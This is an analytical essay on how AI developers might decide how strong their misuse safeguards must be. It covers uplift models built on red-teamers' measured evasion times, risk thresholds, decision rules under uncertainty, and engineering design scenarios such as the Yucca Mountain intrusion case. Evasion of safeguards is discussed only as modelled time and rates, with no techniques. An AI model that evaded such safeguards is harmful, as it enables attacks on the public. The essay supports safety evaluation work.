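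How much protection the delay provides depends on the attacker's patience. Suppose that 40 per cent of attackers would carry on for 20 days but only 10 per cent for 80, that one in twenty of those who get all the answers succeeds, and that nobody succeeds without all the answers. The safeguards then reduce the share of attackers who succeed from 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent, preventing 75 per cent of successes. If 30 per cent of attackers would carry on for 80 days, the safeguards prevent only 25 per cent. The red-teamers would measure the same delay in both cases, so a developer also needs a judgment about attackers' patience to estimate the share of successful attacks its safeguards prevent.

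| Input to the uplift model | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Time needed to evade the safeguards | Measured by red-teamers |
| Delay caused by account bans | Measured, then adjusted by experts |
| Chance of success with an unsafeguarded model, and number of requests a day | Estimated by experts from capability tests |
| Number of attempts a year | Expert judgment |
| Time attackers are willing to spend | Expert judgment |
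| Damage from a successful attack | Expert judgment |
| Chance of success without AI | Expert judgment |

As a simplification, the model also assumes that a fixed number of independent attempts are spread evenly over each year, and that none succeeds in less than two weeks. It assumes that AI affects the risk only by changing how much time an attack takes. It also assumes that attackers make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards, and gain nothing from making more than a fixed number of requests a day. Clymer and colleagues accept that some of these assumptions are false, but think a developer can choose cautious versions of all of them. For example, if easier attacks might attract more attackers, the developer can assume a higher number of attempts.

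The safety case covers only novices, whom Clymer and colleagues define as people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. The developer has to show separately that the model does not add too much risk in any other way, such as by helping experts. The argument also works badly for attacks that need only a few requests, because the developer has less time to notice and respond.

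A model that meets the threshold at release may not meet it once thousands of users have looked for weaknesses and shared what they found. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps its red-teamers working after release. If they find that the risk is on course to exceed the threshold, the developer must strengthen the safeguards or restrict access within a month. Clymer and colleagues tested this deadline in a simulation in which the safeguards failed suddenly and completely. With their example figures, the risk took three months to pass the threshold, so a one-month deadline was short enough. Different figures for how long attacks take could reverse that conclusion.

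They describe their work as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but think an uncertain model is generally more helpful than none. The developer has to supply the risk threshold. Cautious inputs make the estimate safer to rely on, but if every input is very cautious, the model will repeatedly flag adequate safeguards as inadequate, which will burden companies.

### How strong the safeguards would have to be

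A simpler formula shows how much the requirement depends on the inputs. The case is invented. Let N be the number of serious attempts a year and p the chance that one succeeds with unrestricted help from AI. Let b be the share of successes that the safeguards prevent, and T the number of successful attacks a year that society will tolerate. The safeguards are strong enough if

N × p × (1 − b) ≤ T

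which means that b must be at least 1 − T/(N × p). Set T at 0.0001, or one catastrophe in 10,000 years.

| Attempts a year (N) | Chance of success (p) | Successes a year without safeguards (N × p) | Share the safeguards must prevent (b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 99% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 99.99% |

With one serious attempt a decade and a success rate of one in 1,000, the model needs no safeguards. With ten attempts a year and a success rate of one in ten, the safeguards must stop all but one in 10,000 of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. Either case would be hard to rule out for a future model. Each input varies by a factor of 100 between the two cases, so together they change the risk by a factor of 10,000. The forecasts for a major outbreak vary by more than a factor of 100 even within their middle half.

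Showing that safeguards stop 99.99 per cent of attempts takes about 100 times as many tests as showing that they stop 99 per cent. If red-teamers' attempts are a fair sample of attackers' attempts, then by the usual 5 per cent standard, about 300 failed attempts in a row would support the claim that no more than one attempt in 100 gets through. Supporting a claim of one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 failed attempts in a row.

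The choice of T, the tolerable level of risk, matters just as much. With one attempt a year and a success rate of one in 100, the British limit of one in a million would require safeguards that prevent 99.99 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed. The Swiss limit would require 99.9999999 per cent, which no realistic amount of red-teaming could confirm.

Plausible inputs can therefore justify almost any requirement, from no safeguards to safeguards that nobody could build. A company that wants to release a model can pick figures near the lenient end and defend each one separately. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Risk*, a forum post that collects limits from many industries, objects to regulation that would require companies to provide "fake low probabilities backed up by clever experiments". A regulator could limit this problem by applying the ALARP principle, which would require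 even a company whose figures implied that it needed no safeguards to install the cheap and effective ones.

### Which input to measure

Defenders of the method can reply that the formula shows which input is worth measuring. N and p have the same proportional effect on the result, so researchers should study whichever is easier to narrow down. That is probably p, since laboratory trials and capability tests provide at least some evidence about it.

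Suppose such studies showed that p was about 0.1. If N was between 0.1 and 10, the safeguards would have to prevent between 99 and 99.99 per cent of successes, so the developer could start building safeguards that prevent 99 per cent without knowing N. But if p was about 0.001, the requirement for the same range of N would be anywhere from nothing to 99 per cent, and the developer would still need to know how many people would try. Measuring p is therefore most useful if p turns out to be high.

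The developer can also run the calculation backwards. If its safeguards prevent 99 per cent of successful attacks and T is 0.0001, they are strong enough only if N × p is no more than 0.01. The developer must then defend the claim that, without safeguards, attackers would succeed on average at most once a century.

Anterola and colleagues took a similar approach to cyber attacks, using a limit on annual damage instead of T. They estimated, using figures that were mostly their own judgments, that unrestricted public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion a year in harm. To keep the added harm below $1 billion a year, the developer would have to reduce attackers' effective access to about 1.5 per cent of what they would have if the model were public.

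That percentage depends on how much cybercrime already costs the world. Anterola and colleagues took a figure of $500 billion a year from Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), who gave a 90 per cent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Since the added harm rises in proportion to this cost, the permitted access would be about 7.4 per cent at the low end of the interval and 0.74 per cent at the high end. Public access exceeds both limits, so some restriction is needed wherever the true cost falls in that interval, but how strict it must be depends on the cost.

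About 73 per cent of the added harm comes from phishing, email fraud and common malware. The $1 billion limit comes from California's definition of a catastrophe, which applies to a single incident, but Anterola and colleagues compare it with the total harm from many small incidents. They acknowledge the mismatch and use the figure only as a rough reference. A developer that built safeguards to meet this requirement might put most of its effort into preventing ordinary fraud.

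For biological attacks, they set no numerical limit because they found that nobody could observe the number of attempts, the chance of success or the harm. They recommend measuring how much AI raises the chance of success at the practical stages where attackers are now most likely to fail. A future threshold might then apply when a model appears to double the overall chance of success. Reaching that threshold would give the developer a reason to act, but would not determine how strong its safeguards needed to be. With one attempt a year and a tolerable level (T) of 0.0001 successes a year, a rise in the chance of success (p) from 0.001 to 0.002 would require safeguards that prevent 95 per cent of successes, while a rise from 0.01 to 0.02 would require 99.5 per cent.

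## Rules for deciding without probabilities

A developer that cannot estimate how many people will attempt a catastrophic attack must still decide how strong to make its safeguards. It faces what the economist Frank Knight, in 1921, called uncertainty, because it knows the possible outcomes of its choice but not their probabilities. If it also knew the probabilities, it would face risk. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, adds that uncertainty comes in degrees. It is bounded if we know, say, that a probability lies between 1 and 5 per cent, and pure if we don't have even a range.

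Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing under uncertainty. Some would justify building safeguards for a worst case, but they can lead to different choices. In a hypothetical example, a developer has three options and does not know whether a capable attacker will appear. The table shows the loss in each case, counting both the damage from an attack and the benefits users lose.

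| Option | Loss if no capable attacker appears | Loss if one appears |
|---|---|---|
| Basic safeguards | 0 | 100 |
| Strong safeguards | 3 | 40 |
| Withholding the model | 25 | 25 |

The principle of insufficient reason treats cases as equally likely when there is no reason to favour any of them. Sunstein rejects it as arbitrary. In this example, the developer's choice depends on how it divides the possibilities. With the original two cases, the average losses are 50, 21.5 and 25, so the developer chooses strong safeguards. If it instead lists three equally likely cases (no capable attacker, one backed by a state, and one acting alone), the average loss with strong safeguards rises to 27.7, and the developer withholds the model even though it has learned nothing new about attackers.

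### Maximin and minimax regret

Under the maximin rule, the developer chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst losses in the table are 100 for basic safeguards, 40 for strong safeguards and 25 for withholding, so the developer withholds the model. To apply the rule, the developer only has to rank the outcomes, not estimate how much worse one is than another.

Minimax regret requires that extra information. Regret is the difference between the loss from an option and the smallest loss that any available option would have produced in the same circumstances. If L(a, s) is the loss from option a in case s, then

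regret(a, s) = L(a, s) − the smallest L(b, s) among all available options b

The developer chooses the option whose greatest regret is smallest.

| Option | Regret if no capable attacker appears | Regret if one appears | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic safeguards | 0 | 75 | 75 |
| Strong safeguards | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| Withholding the model | 25 | 0 | 25 |

Under minimax regret, the developer chooses strong safeguards. Under maximin, it rejected them because they could lose 40, while withholding the model could lose only 25. Maximin ignores that withholding loses 25 even if nobody attacks, when basic safeguards would have lost nothing. The developer would still have withheld the model if doing so lost 39. Minimax regret counts an unnecessary loss as a mistake because it measures how much worse each option could turn out than the best choice in hindsight.

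The statistician Leonard Savage is usually credited with the regret version of maximin, though he said that his colleague Abraham Wald had largely anticipated it. In *Foundations of Statistics* (1972), Savage thought the difference between the two rules mattered a great deal. He imagined a man who suspects that his ladder is defective. A new one costs 1 unit. Using the old one loses him 10 units if it breaks and gains him 1 if it holds. Under maximin he throws the ladder away "no matter what tests tend to show that it is sound".

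The AI developer can get into the same position. Suppose it has a free intelligence report that is right 99 per cent of the time about whether a capable attacker will appear. It could withhold the model if the report predicts an attacker and release it with basic safeguards otherwise. This policy loses 25.75 on average if there is an attacker, because the report occasionally misses one, and 0.25 on average if there is none. Always withholding loses 25 in both cases, which is less than 25.75, so a developer following maximin ignores the report. A developer following minimax regret uses it, because the policy's greatest regret is only 0.75.

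Under minimax regret, adding an option that the developer would never seriously consider can change the choice among the others. Suppose the developer gets a fourth option, withholding the model and buying a large stock of vaccines, which would lose 60 if no attacker appears and 10 if one does. The best possible result against an attacker is now a loss of 10 instead of 25, so the greatest regret from strong safeguards rises from 15 to 30. Withholding the model without the vaccines still has a greatest regret of 25, so the developer switches to it. The new option is not chosen because its own greatest regret is 60. A company that controls the list of options can therefore influence the result.

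People who favour precaution disagree about which rule expresses it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake is dying and scientists disagree about whether adding iron acetate would save it, make no difference because the lake will recover anyway, or fail. The lake's death counts as a loss of 12, and the chemical's harm to land animals as a loss of 5. The worst outcome is a loss of 17 with the chemical and 12 without it, so maximin favours doing nothing. But the greatest regret is 7 from doing nothing and 5 from adding the chemical, so minimax regret favours adding it. Hansson considers doing nothing the precautionary choice because it avoids the worst case. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it takes account of benefits forgone.

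Savage also adapted the rule for groups whose members agree about the value of each outcome but not about the probabilities. Each member calculates how much worse each option is, on average, than the one they think best. The group then chooses the option for which the largest of these figures is smallest. Suppose one expert puts the probability of a capable attacker at 1 per cent and prefers basic safeguards, while another puts it at 70 per cent and would withhold the model. Strong safeguards are 2.4 worse than the first expert's favourite by that expert's estimate, and 3.9 worse than the second's by the second's estimate. Each expert considers the other's favourite at least 24 worse than their own, so the rule selects strong safeguards even though the experts still disagree about the probability.

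Savage called this group rule "flagrantly undemocratic" because it gives an opinion held by one member as much influence as one held by a hundred. Members might also misstate their probabilities to get the result they want. He would leave out opinions that almost everyone in the field considers absurd, but someone would have to decide which opinions qualify.

### When a worst-case rule is reasonable

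Few people defend maximin as a rule for all decisions. The philosopher John Rawls used it in *A Theory of Justice* to work out what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know their own place in it. He thought that it suited only special circumstances. In 2006 Stephen Gardiner, also a philosopher, used those circumstances to define a limited form of the precautionary principle, the idea that uncertainty about a serious harm does not excuse a failure to prevent it. He would apply maximin only when four conditions hold:

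1. The decision-makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
2. They care relatively little about what they could gain above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes considered are realistic.

Gardiner gives the example of a choice between two gambles. In the first, you either win $100 or get shot. In the second, you either win $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the probabilities, it seems foolish to risk being shot for an extra $50. But someone who knew that the chance of being shot was one in ten million might reasonably take the first gamble.

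In the AI example, the conditions fairly clearly support strong safeguards over basic ones. The developer gives up 3 units to reduce the worst loss from 100 to 40, and most people would care little about the 3. The case for withholding the model is harder to make because it requires that a loss of 40 be unacceptable and that the 22 units given up if no attacker appears be a small sacrifice. If 40 means thousands of deaths and 22 means somewhat slower office software, both conditions may hold. If the 22 includes medical treatments that arrive years late, the second condition fails, and Gardiner's principle does not settle whether to withhold the model.

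Gardiner thought that climate change met his conditions because the cost of cutting emissions was manageable compared with the possible harm. Sunstein disagrees, arguing that a country that followed maximin would spend enough on cutting emissions to raise energy prices sharply and make many people poorer. He makes the same point about AI, where eliminating the worst cases would also eliminate large gains in health and safety. In his view, the conditions are most plausible when avoiding a possible catastrophe costs very little, which is also when they are least needed, because people would pay that cost whatever rule they followed.

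The first condition is also disputed. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) distinguishes dislike of unknown probabilities from a willingness to give worse outcomes extra weight even when the probabilities are known, and argues that the second is the better basis for precaution. A developer who accepted this argument might keep strong safeguards even after a reliable estimate became available, while one who worried only about missing probabilities would have no special reason to do so.

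### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis replaces the question "how likely is the attack?" with "is it more or less likely than a certain figure?" Suppose safeguards cost $200 million a year and would avert 80 per cent of a $100 billion loss. If p is the yearly probability of the attack, they save 0.8 × p × $100 billion a year on average. They pay for themselves if

p > $200 million ÷ (0.8 × $100 billion) = 0.0025

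or 0.25 per cent a year, which is once in 400 years. As with the $9 million filter considered earlier, experts who disagree about the probability can still agree on the safeguards, provided all their estimates are above 0.25 per cent.

The same method helps explain the choice between the developer's three options. If p is now the probability that a capable attacker appears, the average losses are 100p for basic safeguards, 3 + 37p for strong ones and 25 for withholding. Basic safeguards have the lowest average loss if p is below about 5 per cent, strong ones if p is between 5 and 59 per cent, and withholding if p is above 59 per cent. A developer who withholds the model under maximin therefore minimises average losses only if an attacker is more likely than not to appear. The developer should be able to give its reasons for withholding, which may be good ones, such as a special concern about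 catastrophe.

Sunstein (2015), writing about financial regulation, accepts that break-even analysis is less than a full comparison of costs and benefits, but considers it a useful test when important figures are missing. It works best when the uncertainty has limits. In his later article, he imagines a cybersecurity rule that costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Even the lowest figure exceeds the cost, so the regulator should go ahead without knowing where in that range the benefits will fall. The method would not help if the costs and benefits could each be anything from zero to $900 billion.

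Estimates of catastrophic misuse seem to fall between these extremes. In the survey by Parry and colleagues, the middle half of forecasters put the yearly probability of a major man-made outbreak between 0.005 and 1 per cent. If, for illustration, that range applied to the $100 billion attack, safeguards that averted 80 per cent of the loss would be worth buying for up to $4 million a year even at the lowest probability, and too expensive above $800 million even at the highest. Between those prices, including at $200 million, the decision would depend on which forecasters the developer believed. Break-even analysis would quickly identify the safeguards cheap enough to buy and show where more evidence was worth paying for.

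The developer must still estimate the damage and how much of it the safeguards would avert. If the safeguards averted only 40 per cent of the damage, the break-even probability would double to 0.5 per cent. The simple calculation also treats a guaranteed cost of $200 million as equivalent to a 0.2 per cent chance of losing $100 billion. Someone who thought society should pay extra to avoid catastrophe could count the loss twice, which would halve the break-even probability to 0.125 per cent. How much weight to give the loss is an ethical judgment that more evidence about attackers would not settle.

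### Robust decision making

The other rules start with a fixed list of options. In robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed for long-term policy, analysts instead revise a proposed plan repeatedly. They simulate it in hundreds or thousands of possible futures, identify what the bad results have in common, amend the plan and test it again. They aim for a plan that does reasonably well under many different assumptions and that people with different expectations can all accept.

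In the AI example, suppose the developer accepts any option whose average loss is at most 10 above that of the best option. Basic safeguards are acceptable if the probability of a capable attacker is below about 21 per cent, and withholding is acceptable if it is above about 32 per cent. Strong safeguards are acceptable at any probability up to about 86 per cent, so they are the robust choice.

The developer then supposes that strong safeguards work less well than expected, so that a capable attacker causes a loss of 80 instead of 40. Strong safeguards are then acceptable only if the probability of a capable attacker is no more than about 42 per cent. The plan is therefore weakest when attackers are likely and the safeguards are worse than the tests suggested. The developer could keep testing the safeguards after release and prepare to withdraw the model if they failed. This would be a fourth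 option, and it may be better than the three in the original table.

The method still requires judgment about likelihood. Strong safeguards are acceptable over more of the range from 0 to 100 per cent than basic ones, but that matters only if the higher probabilities are plausible. If everyone agreed that the probability was below 1 per cent, both options would be acceptable and basic safeguards would lose less. The result also depends on the choice of 10 as the acceptable margin. Lempert's method makes these choices visible and lets critics try others, which is an advantage when a company does the analysis. However, the company can still choose a range of futures that suits it.

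### The objection from forgone benefits

The economist John Harsanyi made the best-known case against maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), a reply to Rawls. He imagined someone in New York choosing between a tedious, badly paid local job and an excellent job in Chicago that would require taking a plane, which might crash. Because dying in a crash is worse than being bored at work, maximin requires the person to stay in New York, however safe the plane and however good the Chicago job. The rule would also prevent anyone who followed it from ever crossing a street, since they might be hit by a car.

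Harsanyi objected that maximin lets a possible disaster control a decision no matter how unlikely the disaster is. He accepted that maximin sometimes leads to sensible choices, but only when its results are about as good as those from weighing outcomes by their probabilities. When the two methods give very different results, he thought maximin was always wrong.

Defenders can reply that people know plane crashes are rare, so the example is about risk, not uncertainty. Gardiner's first condition would exclude it, and his second probably would too, since the Chicago job is much better. Harsanyi would not have accepted this reply because, like Kaplan and Garrick, he thought that a rational person facing uncertainty should assign personal probabilities to the outcomes and act on them. Sunstein answers that we can infer probabilities from anyone's choices, even a dog's, but those probabilities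 may not be good enough to act on.

The objection about benefits still applies even if the probabilities are unknown. Sunstein imagines a society facing several possible catastrophes of unknown probability and as many lesser but still serious dangers, some of them 90 per cent likely. Under maximin, it would spend all it could on preventing the catastrophes and might have nothing left for the dangers that were almost certain. An AI developer that put its whole safety budget into preventing a biological attack might likewise neglect fraud that was already harming its users.

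Sunstein's own solution is to ask how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much one gives up to avoid it. People can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. In his example, one option could gain 10 or lose 5, and another could gain 15 or lose 6. Maximin favours the first, which makes sense if the difference between losing 5 and losing 6 is a matter of life and death, but not if it is trivial and the extra gain is large.

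Sunstein is more sceptical of maximin as a general policy. *Maximin* (2020) concludes that regulators who followed it would probably reduce well-being, and warns them not to overlook "miracles", the small or unknown chances of enormous benefits from a new technology. But he would accept strong protective measures against a genuine catastrophe of unknown probability if waiting to learn more would be imprudent. For AI safeguards, this favours precautions that leave most of the benefits intact, such as restricting a model's most hazardous biological abilities to vetted users rather than withholding the whole model.

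### Imagined disasters and paralysis

A critic can also defeat a worst-case argument by imagining something worse, so the decision depends on which scenario was raised last. Suppose a critic points out that withholding the model might delay a vaccine during a natural pandemic, with a loss of 120. Withholding now has the worst outcome of the three options, so under maximin the developer switches to strong safeguards. Someone else then describes an attacker who gets past the strong safeguards and causes a loss of 150. If basic safeguards would do no better against that attacker, the developer goes back to withholding.

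Gardiner's fourth condition is meant to stop this by excluding unrealistic outcomes. Sunstein sees a puzzle here, because dismissing an outcome as unrealistic is a judgment about its probability. But that judgment is much easier to make than an estimate. Someone can reject a scenario because it contradicts what biologists know about viruses, without knowing whether the probability of a more ordinary attack is 1 per cent or 0.01 per cent. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Resnik would judge whether a threat is plausible by criteria such as precedent, analogy and consistency with existing scientific knowledge. Engineers make similar judgments when they decide which accidents are credible enough to design for.

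A related complaint is that precaution can forbid both acting and not acting. Sunstein makes this complaint about a strong form of the precautionary principle, which would require regulation whenever an activity might endanger health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. This principle would forbid releasing a powerful model because it might help a terrorist, but it would also forbid banning the release because a ban might lead to deaths by delaying medical research.

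Supporters of precaution reply that hardly anyone defends a principle that strong. Most versions apply only to severe harms, and the dangers of acting and not acting are seldom equal. In the AI example, a developer could compare the deaths an attack might cause with those a delay might cause, and exclude either if there was no credible account of how they would happen. Where both dangers are credible and equally severe, though, precaution gives no reason to prefer either option.

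Weaker versions of the precautionary principle avoid paralysis but may require very little. The Rio Declaration of 1992 says that when serious or irreversible damage is threatened, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. Sunstein (2002), in *The Paralyzing Principle*, considers such versions sensible, but he has also called them trivial because everyone already follows them. The history of asbestos suggests that not everyone does, since regulators waited for proof of a link with lung disease until it was too late to prevent much of the damage. An AI developer would violate the weak principle if it refused to install a cheap filter until a laboratory trial had proved that its model helped novices. The developer could not use the principle to decide whether to install an expensive one.

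*There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, doubts that any single rule can capture precaution. That seems right for AI safeguards. A developer could reasonably use break-even analysis for cheap measures and a limited form of maximin for threats that are credible and intolerable. To use either method, the developer must first describe an attack in enough detail to say how much damage it would do and how well the safeguards would withstand it.

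## Fixed design scenarios in engineering regulation

A design scenario specifies an event or attack that safeguards must withstand. A complete scenario has four parts: an event that engineers must assume will happen, a set of pessimistic conditions, a rule stating which protections they may take into account, and an acceptance criterion, the measurable result that counts as withstanding the event. Without the rule on protections, a company could pass by assuming that its best protection always works, and without an acceptance criterion it could call almost any result a success.

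Three American regulations show how the parts fit together.

| | Nuclear reactor | Chemical plant | Nuclear waste repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed event | A cooling pipe breaks | The largest vessel empties | Someone drills through a waste package |
| Pessimistic conditions | The break has the worst size and location | The weather is hot, with little wind | The package has already degraded, and nobody seals the hole properly |
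| Protections that count | Emergency cooling, minus one failed component | Barriers that work without power or people | The rock and what remains of the man-made barriers |
| Acceptance criterion | The fuel's metal casing stays at or below 2,200°F | The danger zone contains no homes or public places (for the lightest rules) | A nearby resident receives no more than 15 millirem a year |

### The broken pipe

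Nuclear fuel keeps giving off heat after a reactor shuts down. If the reactor loses its cooling water, the fuel can overheat and damage its cladding, the thin metal tubes that hold it. American reactors must therefore have an emergency cooling system. *Acceptance criteria for emergency core cooling systems for light-water nuclear power reactors*, in the eCFR (the US government's online edition of its regulations), contains the test for that system.

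Designers must assume that a pipe breaks and calculate what happens next, for breaks up to a complete rupture of the largest pipe, with water escaping from both ends. The largest break may not be the most severe, so they must also try other sizes and locations until they are confident they have found the worst case. In every case the cladding must stay at or below 2,200°F (about 1,200°C). Other criteria limit how much of the cladding oxidises and how much hydrogen it produces, and require the core to keep a shape that water can still cool.

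An accident assumed for this purpose is called a design basis accident. The 2,200°F limit is the same for a plant with excellent pipes as for one with mediocre pipes, because nobody has to estimate how often the pipes break. Probability enters only after the assumed break, when designers who use a realistic computer model must allow for its errors so that there is "a high level of probability" that the cooling meets the criteria. They can instead use a model with features the regulator prescribes. If they later find a mistake that changes the calculated temperature by more than 50°F, they have 30 days to report it.

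The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, still had this rule in force in July 2026, but it is giving companies other options. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) describes a voluntary licensing route, approved in March, that relies much more on probabilistic analysis. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC proposed further alternatives to its prescriptive rules in July, and that its chairman said these would remove "unnecessary conservatism". Reactor engineers have decades of operating records, which AI developers lack.

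### The emptied tank

Companies that hold large amounts of certain toxic or flammable chemicals must work out how far an accident could do harm, using a scenario prescribed by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Under the current text in the eCFR, the operator of a plant with a toxic gas must normally assume that the vessel or pipe holding the most gas releases all of it in ten minutes. The operator must also assume that the release happens at ground level, on a day as hot as any in the past three years, with a wind of only 1.5 metres per second and very stable air, so the gas disperses slowly. An operator can assume less severe wind and air stability only if local records show that conditions were never as bad as the standard ones during those three years. If a release from a smaller vessel near the site boundary would endanger people further beyond the site, the operator must use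 that vessel instead.

The operator can count passive protections, which work without power or human action, but only if they would survive the accident and still function. If 10 cubic metres of a toxic liquid spill onto a smooth floor, the operator must assume that the liquid spreads until it is one centimetre deep, forming a pool of 1,000 square metres. A wall that confined the spill to 100 square metres would cut the evaporation rate to roughly a tenth, and the operator could include that reduction. The operator could not count an automatic shut-off valve, even if it worked 99 times in 100.

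Operators can count written procedures as a protection under the rule. If the procedures keep a 10-tonne tank no more than half full, the operator can assume that it holds 5 tonnes. This is surprising, because the calculation then depends on staff following the procedures, while automatic valves cannot be counted at all.

Operators of plants with stricter obligations must also analyse a second, milder accident that is more likely than the worst case and, if possible, still reaches beyond the site. In this analysis they can assume typical weather and count active protections, such as valves, that would survive the accident. They must judge which of the two accidents is more likely, but they do not have to give either a probability.

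In the worst-case test, a plant's operator calculates how far away the gas would still be dangerous and reports that distance. If no homes or public places lie within it, and the process has caused no off-site harm in the past five years, the operator qualifies for the lightest set of requirements. Otherwise it must run an accident prevention programme. The scenario therefore determines when further safeguards are due, rather like an AI developer's capability threshold, though most plants can't fail the test in the way that a reactor design can.

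### The assumed driller

Some design scenarios concern a company's own equipment, such as a pipe or a tank. For the proposed repository for highly radioactive waste at Yucca Mountain, Nevada, regulators had to consider that someone thousands of years in the future might drill into it without knowing it was there. *Review of Scenario Selection Approaches for Performance Assessment of High-Level Waste Repositories* (Bonano and Baca, 1994) recounts that Congress asked the National Academy of Sciences whether scientists could predict the probability of such an intrusion over 10,000 years. The Academy concluded that there was no scientific basis for an estimate.

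The EPA explained in the Federal Register (2001) that its safety standard, which was meant to protect public health, had to address intrusion because a borehole could release radioactive material and the Academy had found no scientifically defensible way to rule intrusion out. The agency reached this conclusion even though it accepted that Yucca Mountain had few resources worth drilling for and that people looking for water were more likely to drill in the valleys nearby.

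The EPA followed the Academy's advice to specify a typical intrusion and ask only about its consequences. Under the NRC's *Human intrusion scenario*, the Department of Energy, which would build the repository, must assume that:

- people exploring for groundwater drill a single borehole, using the methods now common in the region;
- the hole goes straight through a degraded waste package and into the aquifer below;
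- nobody seals the hole carefully, and natural processes gradually alter it;
- no solid waste falls down the hole, so radioactive material reaches the aquifer only in water;
- no unlikely natural event adds to the release.

The Department must also work out the earliest time at which a package would be so degraded that drillers would not notice hitting it, and assume the drilling happens then. The EPA thought that much degradation would take at least thousands of years, because drillers would probably need special equipment to get through an intact package.

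The person who receives the dose is hypothetical too. In the 2001 standard, this person lives about 18 kilometres south of the repository, eats some locally grown food and drinks two litres of water a day from the most contaminated part of the aquifer at that distance. One commenter objected that a well would be unlikely to hit the most contaminated part. The EPA replied that it was not trying to predict who would receive a dose, and called the assumption "a reasonable test of the performance of the repository". The drilling scenario had the same purpose. In that scenario, the annual dose to this person could not exceed 15 millirem, the same limit as for an undisturbed repository.

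### Why the regulators did not ask for a probability

Elsewhere in the same assessment, the Department's analysts did use probabilities for rare events. They put the chance that volcanic activity would disrupt the repository at about one in 60 million a year, according to EPA's *Public-Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2001). Over 10,000 years that is about one in 6,000. Intrusion was therefore hard to estimate because it depended on people, not because it was rare.

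The EPA required analysts to vary their assumptions about geology, groundwater and climate, because it thought science could put reasonable bounds on them. It told them to assume that people's technology, knowledge, diet and way of life would stay as they are today. The EPA chose this as a working assumption, not a forecast, because it thought there was practically no limit to the predictions one could make about future societies, and that considering many of them would make decisions much harder without making anyone demonstrably safer.

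A prescribed scenario also prevents disputes over which scenarios to analyse. Bonano and Baca, who reviewed the methods used in several countries, found that experts relied heavily on subjective judgment and that no method could guarantee a complete list of scenarios. They thought this would cause the most trouble between a repository's builder and its regulator, who might use different methods and produce different lists.

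Public commenters disagreed widely about the scenario. Some wanted the Department to assume several boreholes, or drilling for other purposes, while others thought intrusion so improbable that the scenario was useless. The EPA replied in the Federal Register that none of the alternatives came with a good enough reason to depart from the Academy's advice. That settled the argument, though it did not prove that one borehole was the right number. The EPA left the NRC free to require more scenarios if they were needed for the NRC's licensing decision.

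It also left the NRC to decide how radioactive material would get out of the package and down the hole. The EPA's version of the scenario, in the eCFR's *What are the circumstances of the human intrusion?*, does not mention solid waste. The NRC assumed that no solid waste falls down the hole, which probably makes the test easier to pass. Even a scenario that appears fully specified can become stricter or more lenient when someone fills in the details.

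### What the regulators left out

The most striking omission is the drilling crew. A drill that went through a waste package could bring radioactive material straight to the surface, where it might harm the drillers or anyone living there. The EPA excluded this exposure because it would depend on how the crew drilled, not on how well the repository contained its waste. The exposure would be much the same at a good repository as at a bad one, so analyzing it would not help a regulator tell them apart.

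That is a sound way to design a test, but it means the test does not measure all the harm an intrusion could do. A repository could meet the standard even if the scenario would kill the entire crew.

The regulators also left out unlikely natural events, such as a volcanic eruption in the years after the drilling. The NRC later gave "unlikely" a numerical definition. Although nobody had to estimate the probability of the drilling, analysts still needed probabilities to decide which natural events to combine with it.

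### What a passing result shows

Let d be the calculated annual dose from the assumed borehole, and q the probability that someone drills it. A risk-based analysis would use the average dose, q × d. Since q cannot be greater than 1,

q × d ≤ d

If d is below the limit, the average dose from that borehole is also below the limit, whatever q is. The regulators assumed that the drilling happens, so they did not need q, which nobody knew how to estimate.

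The result applies only to the specified borehole. Suppose one hole would produce a dose of 4 millirem a year and each further hole would add the same amount. The repository would pass the test with one hole, but four would produce 16 millirem, which is over the limit. The calculation doesn't estimate how many holes, if any, people will drill. A repository that failed the test might also still be safe if nobody ever drilled there.

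The acceptance criterion can also make a scenario much less demanding than it looks. In the 2001 version, the dose limit applied only to the first 10,000 years. If the waste packages were strong enough to delay the assumed drilling beyond then, the Department would have to publish the later doses in its environmental impact statement but would not have to keep them below any limit. A court struck down the 10,000-year cut-off. The EPA then proposed to take account of the highest dose whenever it occurred, while keeping the 15-millirem limit for the first 10,000 years (Federal Register, 2009), and issued its final amendments in October 2008.

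The scenario may not have made the repository any safer. The EPA concluded in its economic assessment that the intrusion standard added nothing to the project's cost, because the Department already needed the same data for the main dose limit. It also found that its standards had not influenced the design. The Department had adopted stronger waste packages because of what it learned about the site, advice from outside reviewers and a wish to reduce uncertainty. The EPA had an interest in showing that its rule was cheap, but if it was right, the scenario served as a check on a design that engineers had chosen for other reasons.

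### What carries over to AI misuse

An AI developer is in much the same position as the EPA. It can't forecast whether anyone will use its model to attempt a biological attack, and it has no good grounds for ruling that out. It could therefore assume that a specified person makes the attempt and test whether the safeguards stop them.

A safeguard requirement for AI could also borrow the EPA's reason for excluding the drilling crew. An attack by a terrorist who never uses the model may do great harm, and governments would still have to worry about it. But no safeguard on the model would make a difference to that attack, so including it would not help anyone judge the safeguards.

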